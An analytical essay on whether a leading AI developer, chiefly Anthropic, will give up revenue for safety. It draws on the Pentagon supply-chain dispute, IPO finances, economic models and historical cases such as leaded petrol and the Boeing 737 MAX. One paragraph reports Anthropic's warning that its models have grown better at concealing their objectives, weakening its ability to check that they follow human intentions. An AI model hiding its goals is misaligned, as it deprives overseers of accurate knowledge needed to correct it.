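Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August 2026. A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning in detail.

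| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
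| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two results are compatible because the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so even her ruling does not entitle a developer to keep a customer that dislikes its values.

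Anthropic had said that it could not switch Claude off remotely, and its two limits were only contract terms. The appeals court's majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a value that a developer trains into its model could count as a risk even if the developer means well and is open about it.

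On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

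### The customers Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic could have kept the two limits fairly cheaply if it had lost only its agreement with the Pentagon, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. But it told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The potential loss was at least twenty times the agreement's annual value because the government had also threatened the business of other companies that used Claude.

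More than a hundred business customers quickly contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work has nothing to do with weapons. Trade associations for government contractors reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

Anthropic's estimate of billions comes from its own evidence in a lawsuit and covers losses expected if the restrictions took full effect. Lin provisionally blocked the restrictions on 26 March, which limited the damage. The protection may have been incomplete, since the Pentagon's chief technology officer said at the time that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The government pointed out that Anthropic's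 valuation had risen since the dispute began. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court called the danger to the company a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

The refusal also attracted users to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the following days, Axios reported. Downloads do not show how many people stayed or paid, and other publicity may have contributed. Still, the refusal protected strangers and appealed to people who gained little from it directly. Employees of OpenAI and Google, whom those companies would not want to lose, also filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic.

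These benefits went to a company that had publicly stood up to the government. A second company that did the same would probably get less attention, and the threat to its business would be as large or larger. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A rival that wanted to copy Anthropic's limits now knows that it could lose far more than the contract it turns down.

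## Arguments against relying on a market leader

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up revenue for its values. Critics think counting on this would be a mistake. Some doubt that a leader will usually want to act, and others doubt that its choices deserve to be copied. Much of the argument is about Anthropic, which describes safety as its reason for existing, so an objection that holds for Anthropic probably also holds for developers that promise less.

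### The firm in front may be the least careful

Precautions slow a developer down, and the leader is the developer that has moved fastest. Other things being equal, the leader has therefore probably taken fewer precautions than its competitors. If so, it is a poor choice to rely on for restraint.

This selection effect is weaker when factors other than caution matter more to who wins the race. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Suppose one team always chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the other always chooses 0.4. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the less careful team wins 82% of the time. If capability can be anything up to 5, so that talent, money and luck matter much more than caution, the less careful team wins only 58% of the time.

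AI developers differ greatly in money and talent, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. Strong teams also have more room to be cautious, while teams that know they are weak take the biggest risks. Selection is a reason to expect somewhat less of a leader, but it doesn't show that the leader is reckless.

A similar process can happen inside one company, if it gives up the practices that hold it back. Critics accuse Anthropic of this. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capability. After talking with Amodei in October 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen had much the same impression, that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees have said that the earlier restraint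 was a strategy for the time and never a commitment, but in either case it ended at about the point where continuing it would have become expensive.

People disagree about whether a company that fears AI should compete to build it. The programmer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. Jaan Tallinn, who did invest, accepts that such critics have a point, but he doubts that the world would be obviously better if he had declined, since the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. Other defenders argue that if careful researchers avoided frontier AI work, less careful people would do the same work only slightly later.

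Critics answer that each serious new competitor makes the others hurry. In Gan's model, adding firms raises the risk of catastrophe, which supports this claim. But the firms in the model are identical, so it cannot be used to estimate how much safer a newcomer would have to be to offset the extra pressure.

### Bills that assume growth

Frontier developers commit years in advance to paying for computing power. They can meet those bills only if revenue keeps growing, and costly safety measures can slow that growth. A leader with large enough commitments therefore has to put revenue first, whatever its executives believe.

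Anthropic published its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The figures below come from the version of its prospectus filed on 2 November 2026, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter |
| Operating expenses | $17.5 billion |
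| Operating loss | $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6 billion |
| Commitments to future spending | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic's commitments matter more than its operating loss, which is not very informative. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and $2 billion of its expenses was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If Anthropic paid the commitments evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the commitments total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

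On the other hand, Anthropic has a great deal of cash. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before any launch a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Anthropic could probably afford such a delay, during which it could keep selling its existing models. If it lost as much growth as it had in the latest quarter, it would forgo about $5.4 billion, less than 4% of the money available to it. Even a quarter with no revenue would use up only about 12%. Later in November the company raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

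Anthropic's obligations do not rule out a pause of a few months. A slowdown of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic's bills would continue while its revenue stayed too low to pay them.

Shareholders expect growth too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calculates that the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic reportedly wanted was about 31 times its annualized revenue in July. Morningstar also advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so other investors cannot outvote them on those matters. But investors can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money again.

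In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees little sign in the prospectus that Anthropic plans to slow down by itself. By his reading, the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Customers with nowhere else to go

More market power may lead to a worse product, because a dominant firm can ignore customers who want a precaution. The same power could let the firm take precautions without losing the customers who dislike them, which appeals to people who hope for a dominant leader.

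*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence 1975) shows that a monopolist neglects its keener customers' wishes about quality. A firm that sells one product at one price must keep the price low enough for its marginal buyer, the one closest to not buying, so it can raise the price for an improvement only by what that buyer would pay for it. The benefit to customers as a whole depends on the average buyer, and the firm can't learn from its prices how much its keener customers value quality.

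Suppose an AI company with no rivals has two customers, a lawyer and a casual user. It can offer a standard assistant, which costs nothing to run, or a more candid one, which costs $3 a month per customer. It could also deliberately make the standard assistant worse. The table shows the most each customer would pay per month.

| Version | Lawyer | Casual user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $30 | $20 |
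| Candid | $38 | $21 |
| Degraded | $25 | $19 |

If the company sells only the standard version, it earns the most, $40, by charging both customers $20. If it sells only the candid version, it could keep $36 after costs by charging both customers $21, or $35 by charging $38 and selling only to the lawyer. It therefore sells the standard version, although candor is worth $9 to the two customers together and would cost only $6 to provide.

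A monopolist can also provide too much quality. If the casual user valued candor at $8 and the lawyer at $1, the company would adopt it even at a cost of $5 per customer, which is more than it would be worth. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) shows that quality is always too low when the price is fixed. The firm then earns nothing extra from improvements that please only the customers it already has. The quality of a free chatbot may also be too low if each user brings in a fixed amount of advertising revenue.

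The company in the example could instead sell two versions. If it charged the casual user $20 for the standard version, it could charge the lawyer up to $28 for the candid one before she switched to the cheaper product. It would then earn $45 after costs. But it could earn $48 by replacing the standard version with the degraded one at $19, because the lawyer would then pay up to $32 for the candid version. Mussa and Rosen, in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, found that a monopolist selling several versions generally has this incentive to offer less than the right quality to everyone except the buyers who value quality most.

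These models assume that buyers judge quality correctly, and they leave out harm to strangers.

One objection is that no AI developer was a monopolist in late 2026, and a firm with competitors has to protect its reputation. Nolan reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts alone reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. But a leader that must worry about its customers also lacks the freedom that people want it to use for their benefit. A leader with real market power could, for example, refuse to flatter its users and keep most of them, though in these models it has no reason to.

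### A judge in its own case

A leader will make a sacrifice only if it decides that it is far enough ahead and that the danger is serious enough. It earns more if it decides that either condition is not met, so even an honest leader will tend to find that its lead is too short or that the danger is manageable.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. Sharma explains that the board and the company's trustees must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other developers' systems. He considers these real safeguards, but asks whether they would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

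In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if controlling advanced AI might be extremely hard, unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. Critics say the company has not explained which findings would lead it to call for a halt. Without such a criterion, a company can treat every worrying result as a reason for more research.

The evidence may also become harder to interpret. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions might decline. It also acknowledged that the models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a flaw in them could undermine the research meant to find it. Nolan (2026) covers these warnings in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

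Somebody has to make the judgment, though, and the developer knows its models best. A government has its own interests, as the Pentagon dispute showed. Anthropic has also accepted one outside check without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz notes that it will let evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could make it harder for the company to deceive itself, but they would not make the final decision.

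Anthropic also acknowledges the danger. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. People who build frontier models despite believing this usually think that somebody else would do it less carefully. This may be true, but it is also very convenient for the company, and almost any developer could make the same argument.

### Why a leader might be careful anyway

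Anthropic needs its staff, and many of them joined because of its mission. One employee who joined in 2021 wrote down in advance what would be grounds for quitting, including a severe or wilful breach of the company's safety framework. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

The staff now also have a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reported in November that the share sale would make the average employee worth over $40 million and at least 400 early recruits worth $100 million or more. Someone that rich can afford to resign on principle, at least once they can sell their shares, but they also lose more if a safety measure lowers the share price. Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*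 (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero.

The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which makes personal greed a less convincing explanation of what they do. But they still have a reason to want a higher share price, because it would give them more money for good causes.

Liability is a weak restraint on the worst risks. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

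A catastrophe might also destroy the leader, which gives it a selfish reason for caution, but that reason is too weak. Suppose a delay costs Anthropic $5.4 billion and the company is worth $2 trillion. The delay is worthwhile for shareholders if it lowers the chance of a company-destroying disaster by at least 0.27 percentage points. If the same disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year's economic output, the delay is worthwhile for the world at one-fiftieth of that reduction, or 0.0054 percentage points. A leader that served only its shareholders would reject any equally expensive precaution that reduced the risk by an amount between those two figures, even if it understood the danger perfectly.

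As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this leaves the company wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come if pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. The mission is the most important of these replies because only it could lead Anthropic to take a precaution that loses its shareholders money, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to verify.

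### One company's values in most AI systems

If the leader does act and its rivals copy it, people who never chose the company would live with its answers to contested questions. Kreps also warned of "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. People who agree that much may all overlook the same problem.

Copying would also spread the leader's mistakes. If five developers each have a 10% chance of getting an important rule wrong and they decide independently, the chance that all five get it wrong is 1 in 100,000. If four copy the first, the chance is 1 in 10. This matters most where people benefit from having an alternative. A voter who gets slanted advice from one assistant can compare it with another's, but that helps only if the second assistant doesn't have the same slant.

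Copying has the opposite effect on safeguards against biological weapons, because one weakly protected model is enough for someone who wants to build such weapons. If the five developers choose their safeguards independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets them wrong, compared with 10% if they all copy the first. The objection is therefore much stronger against copying a leader's values than against copying its safeguards against serious harm.

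Outsiders also have little right to information. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote so much about the risks to investors and so little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A share prospectus exists to inform investors, so his complaint is more a criticism of the law than of Anthropic. But the public does have more at stake than the shareholders and gets less information.

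Defenders can reply that every assistant has some character, and that a company that declines to choose one leaves the choice to user ratings or its largest customers. A leader can also make its values easier to challenge by publishing its reasons and inviting criticism, and it can reduce the influence that critics object to by leaving contested questions to users, though none of these steps gives outsiders a vote on its values.

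### Standards that cost rivals more

A firm can profit from a standard that raises its own costs if the standard raises its rivals' costs more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new testing requirement costs every developer $50 million a year. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on the requirement, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend a quarter. If the start-up left the market, the remaining firms could charge more. A leader's support for a standard is therefore weak evidence that the standard is good for anyone else.

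Raising competitors' costs can be much cheaper than selling at a loss to ruin them. The economist Oliver Williamson saw an example in the American coal industry, where an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small producers, which relied on labour, than for large mechanized ones.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, describes the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which companies that profit from a rule join forces with campaigners who believe in it. The companies may sincerely share the campaigners' concerns, but the institute believes the resulting rules still tend to burden small firms and newcomers most.

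A leader can also have a selfish reason to want rules that benefit the public. If a common rule eases the pressure to cut safety, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue, the leader gains even if the rule drives no competitor out of the market.

The fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is also hard to explain as an attempt to hurt smaller rivals. The bill covered only a narrow class of very advanced models, yet much of the industry opposed it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that Anthropic first opposed the bill and later gave it hedged support. If the leading developers had expected the bill to protect them from competition, they should have welcomed it.

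Critics of Anthropic use the same episode to make a different accusation, that it works to weaken rules that would slow everyone down. A company could do both, resisting rules that bind itself and supporting rules that mainly bind others. It therefore helps to ask which developers a proposed standard would burden most. A rule limited to the most capable models falls mostly on the leaders and spares start-ups, so a leader that supports it is less likely to be trying to keep them out of the market. A rule that burdens careless developers more than careful ones is no reason for suspicion, since a safety standard is supposed to discourage carelessness.

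## Dominant firms that chose profit over a norm

Leading firms in older industries have had to choose between profit and the public interest, and some chose profit. General Motors and its partners introduced leaded petrol, which stayed in use for six decades. American cigarette makers denied that smoking caused cancer. Facebook promised not to track its users and later did. Boeing sold an airliner without telling pilots about software that could push its nose down.

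These four cases are here because they went wrong, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens. Leaders in some other industries raised standards instead.

A firm may break a norm because it would lose customers to a rival if it behaved well, or because nobody can punish it. A longer lead would put an AI developer under less pressure from rivals but also make it harder to punish, so anyone who hopes for a dominant leader needs to know which of these two causes has done the harm.

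### Leaded petrol

In early car engines, fuel often ignited at the wrong moment, which wasted power and made a knocking noise. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol prevented this, at a cost of about a penny. In *Ethyl*, Kovarik (2005) uses company memos, government files and newspapers to reconstruct what followed.

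Ford sold more than half of all American cars at the time, so GM did not dominate the industry, but it had powerful partners. DuPont, a chemical company that owned part of GM, made the lead additive. In August 1924, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. Between 1930 and 1976, about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

The companies had plenty of warning that leaded petrol could be dangerous. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and scientists from MIT, Harvard and Yale wrote to GM about adding it to petrol. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked for years on the additive, tetraethyl lead, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked GM whether the additive might endanger the public. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously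 but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale two months later, in February 1923.

Workers who made the additive soon began to die. In October 1924, men at Standard Oil's new refinery in New Jersey hallucinated and became violent, and five died within a week. DuPont engineers had visited the refinery the month before and thought its precautions "grossly inadequate". Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths at three sites, while the figures in The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* add up to 17. Midgley blamed careless workers and poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

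GM and Standard Oil then argued that they had no alternative to lead, though their own papers contradict this. Midgley told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that no other known material could do the job, and executives repeated this at a Public Health Service conference in May. But Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking. Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and four months after the conference one of its executives told GM that such blends were as good as leaded petrol or better.

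The alternatives might not have cost drivers much. Ford told a member of the government's expert committee that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. A blend needed 10% to 20% alcohol to match lead, so each gallon would have contained 1 to 4 cents' worth, and the alcohol would have replaced some of the petrol. On those figures, the switch would have cost at most 3 cents a gallon more than lead. But the estimate came from GM's main competitor, and supply could have been a problem. Midgley's sales estimates imply a national market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so even a 10% blend would have needed 600 million gallons of alcohol. In an earlier paper, *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik acknowledged that the archival record was still fragmentary.

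GM's own profits depended much more on the choice, because anyone could blend alcohol into petrol but GM controlled the use of lead. Midgley expected lead to earn 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, or about $36 million a year.

Competition explains some of the haste. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told a colleague to treat production "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. But that doesn't explain why the companies kept selling lead for decades after they had won.

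The 1925 conference was the best chance to stop them. Its organizers had planned to meet for several days and hear from inventors of substitutes, but they adjourned after one day without hearing from the inventors. In January 1926, the expert committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might prove dangerous and that research must continue. Independent research then stalled for about 40 years. Most of the research in that period came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who maintained that the body could cope with lead below a certain level.

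Outsiders eventually broke this hold. While trying to measure the age of the earth, the geochemist Clair Patterson found so much lead contaminating his samples that he began to study its source. He published his warning in 1965 and lost research funding for it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then pushed carmakers towards catalytic converters, which lead ruins. GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now favoured the converters. It helped to get rid of leaded petrol once it no longer earned money from it.

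The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973. Ethyl sued, winning in 1974 but losing in 1976. By January 1986, 63 years after leaded petrol was first sold, the agency had cut the lead in American petrol by more than 98% from its 1970 level. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The World Bank later estimated that the health care savings from removing lead were more than ten times the cost.

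### The cigarette makers' joint strategy

Half a dozen companies sold nearly every cigarette in the United States in 1953, though none controlled the market alone. That year an experiment showed that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours on the skin of mice, and in December company leaders met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. In *Final Opinion*, the 2006 federal judgment against the companies, Judge Gladys Kessler traced a conspiracy to mislead the public to that meeting, according to CNNMoney (2006).

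In January 1954 most of the cigarette companies published a joint advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put their customers' health above every other business consideration and to pay for research into smoking. By doing so, they publicly accepted the norm that a company should find out whether its product is dangerous and tell people.

Privately, they already had reason to think it was. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published research in early 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. The companies publicly disputed both points into the 1990s. According to a summary of the judgment republished by the Hong Kong campaign group Clear The Air, Kessler found that the companies controlled nicotine levels to keep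 smokers addicted and denied doing so.

Honesty would have cost these companies far more than it would have cost GM. They had no harmless cigarette to sell, so telling smokers the truth would have meant advising them to give up the companies' main product. The bad news alone reduced American cigarette sales in 1953 and 1954. The case is therefore a poor guide to AI safety measures that only delay a product or make it a little worse, but a better one to what an industry might do if the evidence suggested that it should stop selling its product altogether.

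Competition could have exposed the danger sooner, because a company with a safer product has a reason to talk about the risks of its rivals' products. The joint strategy suppressed that kind of competition, though not completely. In 1968 a research director at Philip Morris complained in a memo that some competitors were studying the biological effects of smoking in their own laboratories, despite a "gentlemen's agreement" in the industry.

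When the companies did compete on health, smokers had no way to check what they were buying. From 1952 to 1956, Lorillard advertised that the filter in Kent cigarettes protected smokers, but the filter contained asbestos. Later the companies sold "light" cigarettes, although people who switched to them tended to inhale more deeply. Kessler barred the companies from using such labels. Ed Sweda, an anti-smoking lawyer, told CNNMoney that about 80% of American smokers smoked light cigarettes at the time.

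Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, was the first to break with the rest of the industry, at a time when it was struggling to survive the lawsuits against it. In 1997 it admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. A year later, a settlement with 46 states closed the industry's joint research council and its lobbying group. The federal government sued in 1999. In the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), Philip Morris USA and the other companies argued that the government had not met the requirements of the racketeering law it was using, but Judge Kessler disagreed.

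Even then the companies avoided the largest penalty. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow this. The appeals court later upheld part of Kessler's decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010 (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*). The court-ordered corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*), more than 60 years after the companies promised to put health first.

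### Facebook's promises about privacy

Facebook entered a crowded market and used privacy to attract users. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, Srinivasan (2019) argues that the company kept its privacy promises only while users could go elsewhere. Srinivasan focuses on the 2004 privacy policy, in which Facebook said it would not use cookies to collect private information from any user. Cookies are small files that a website leaves on visitors' computers to recognize them later.

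A site can normally read only its own cookies, and only when somebody visits it. But if other websites include Facebook's code in their pages, each visitor's browser also contacts Facebook, which can then record who is reading what. Facebook offered websites such code twice, with different results.

| Date | What Facebook did | Competition at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Promised not to collect private information with cookies | MySpace had 5 million users and Facebook had 1 million |
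| November 2007 | Launched Beacon, which reported what users did on other sites, and soon retreated | MySpace still had about twice as many users |
| February 2009 | Promised users a vote on changes to its privacy policy | MySpace had stopped growing |
| April 2010 | Offered websites the Like button and said it would not use it for commercial tracking | MySpace was advertising better privacy controls |
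| December 2012 | Abolished the votes | Facebook had more than a billion users |
| 2014 | Began using people's activity on other sites to sell advertising | Google closed its rival network, Orkut |

Beacon is the best evidence that competition had restrained Facebook. When users rented a film or saved a recipe on a partner's website, a box let them decline to share this on Facebook. A Facebook vice president assured *The New York Times* that the company received no information about people who declined. Within hours, a security researcher showed that Facebook did receive this information, and that Beacon also reported on people who had logged out. About 50,000 people signed a petition, partners withdrew, and Mark Zuckerberg apologized and let users opt out. Facebook later closed Beacon.

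By 2014 the Like button had given Facebook much the same ability to track people across the internet, but on far more sites, and this time the company did not have to retreat. Its ambition seems to have been similar in both years, but it had become harder for users to leave.

Facebook could afford to keep the promise. In 2010, before it used tracking in this way, it earned $606 million on revenue of $1.97 billion. Apple's 2021 rule requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people gives a rough measure of the later cost. Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated that the rule would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue.

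Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019), a post by an economist who joined Facebook early, questions whether Facebook's statements were promises, since the writer had not read them that way. The objection is fair for some of the vaguer assurances, but "do not and will not" is hard to read as anything but a promise. A columnist in BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* called her reading of the history "selective, although not inaccurate".

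In November 2025, a court also rejected a related argument, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) claim that Meta held a monopoly in personal social networking. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge James Boasberg wrote that the distinction between social networking and social media had broken down. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* explains that he found Meta's products had continuously improved, rather than declined in quality. That finding counts against the broad claim that Facebook used its power to offer a worse service. It is much less relevant to the 2014 decision because, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes, the ruling concerned Meta's current position, regardless of any power it had earlier.

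Srinivasan's sequence of events fits her explanation well but does not rule out the other explanations. Facebook sold shares to the public in 2012, and their price halved within four months, so investors were pressing it for revenue just as its rivals were disappearing. It also competed for advertisers with Google, which tracked people too. Snapchat, which deleted messages after they had been read, was already attracting users who cared about privacy. Facebook probably faced pressure from advertisers and investors while it could disregard its users' wishes without consequence.

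Nobody has fully ended Facebook's tracking of users. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement, and Germany's competition authority ordered it to stop combining data from different sources without consent. Facebook appealed the German order, and the case continued until 2024. Apple probably did more to reduce tracking than either regulator, since it wanted to sell phones and had little to lose from limiting it.

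### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Boeing's only serious competitor in large passenger jets was the European company Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The main official account of Boeing's response is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

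In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new aircraft for later in the decade. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, later called the 737 MAX. An industry analyst estimated the cost of the update at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

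The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could cause a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

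Boeing's employees found many of the problems years before the crashes:

- In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four.
- In 2013 staff decided to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and more pilot training.
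- In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS go wrong.
- In March 2016 managers gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change.

Fixing MCAS would have been cheap, and Boeing later connected it to both sensors. Training pilots would have been expensive, because Boeing had told airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if this turned out to be untrue. The company also cut or considered cutting thousands of hours of testing, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

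Boeing had money for safety despite pressure from Airbus. Between 2013 and 2019 it paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back shares. The extra $7 billion for a new aircraft would have been about 12% of that total. But a new design would have taken years longer, and Airbus would have been collecting orders in the meantime.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft, following China, the European Union and Canada. By then the MAX had been carrying passengers for 22 months. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than it had saved by not designing a new aircraft.

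Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. There were also failings outside Boeing, including poor maintenance at Lion Air. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. This shows that a crew could survive the failure, but also how much pilots needed the right information.

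Boeing was able to hide the problem because the FAA's oversight was weak. The FAA let some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four occasions when these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". Strict oversight can let firms compete hard without cutting safety, but only if the overseer finds out what the firms know.

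### Pressure and impunity compared

Imagining each firm with one fewer rival helps separate competition from other causes. Without Airbus, Boeing would have had no reason to hurry and could have kept selling the older 737 while it designed a replacement, so competition drove the choice that led to MCAS. In the other cases, having one fewer rival would probably have made no difference or made things worse.

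| Case | Main cause | Who ended the practice | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Impunity, after an early rush | Federal regulators | 63 years from first sale to near-elimination |
| Cigarettes | Impunity through a joint strategy | State and federal lawsuits | 45 years to the settlement with the states |
| Facebook | Impunity with users, plus pressure for advertising revenue | Nobody fully, though Apple and regulators set limits | 7 years to Apple's limits |
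| 737 MAX | Pressure from Airbus | Aviation regulators | 22 months from first passenger flight |

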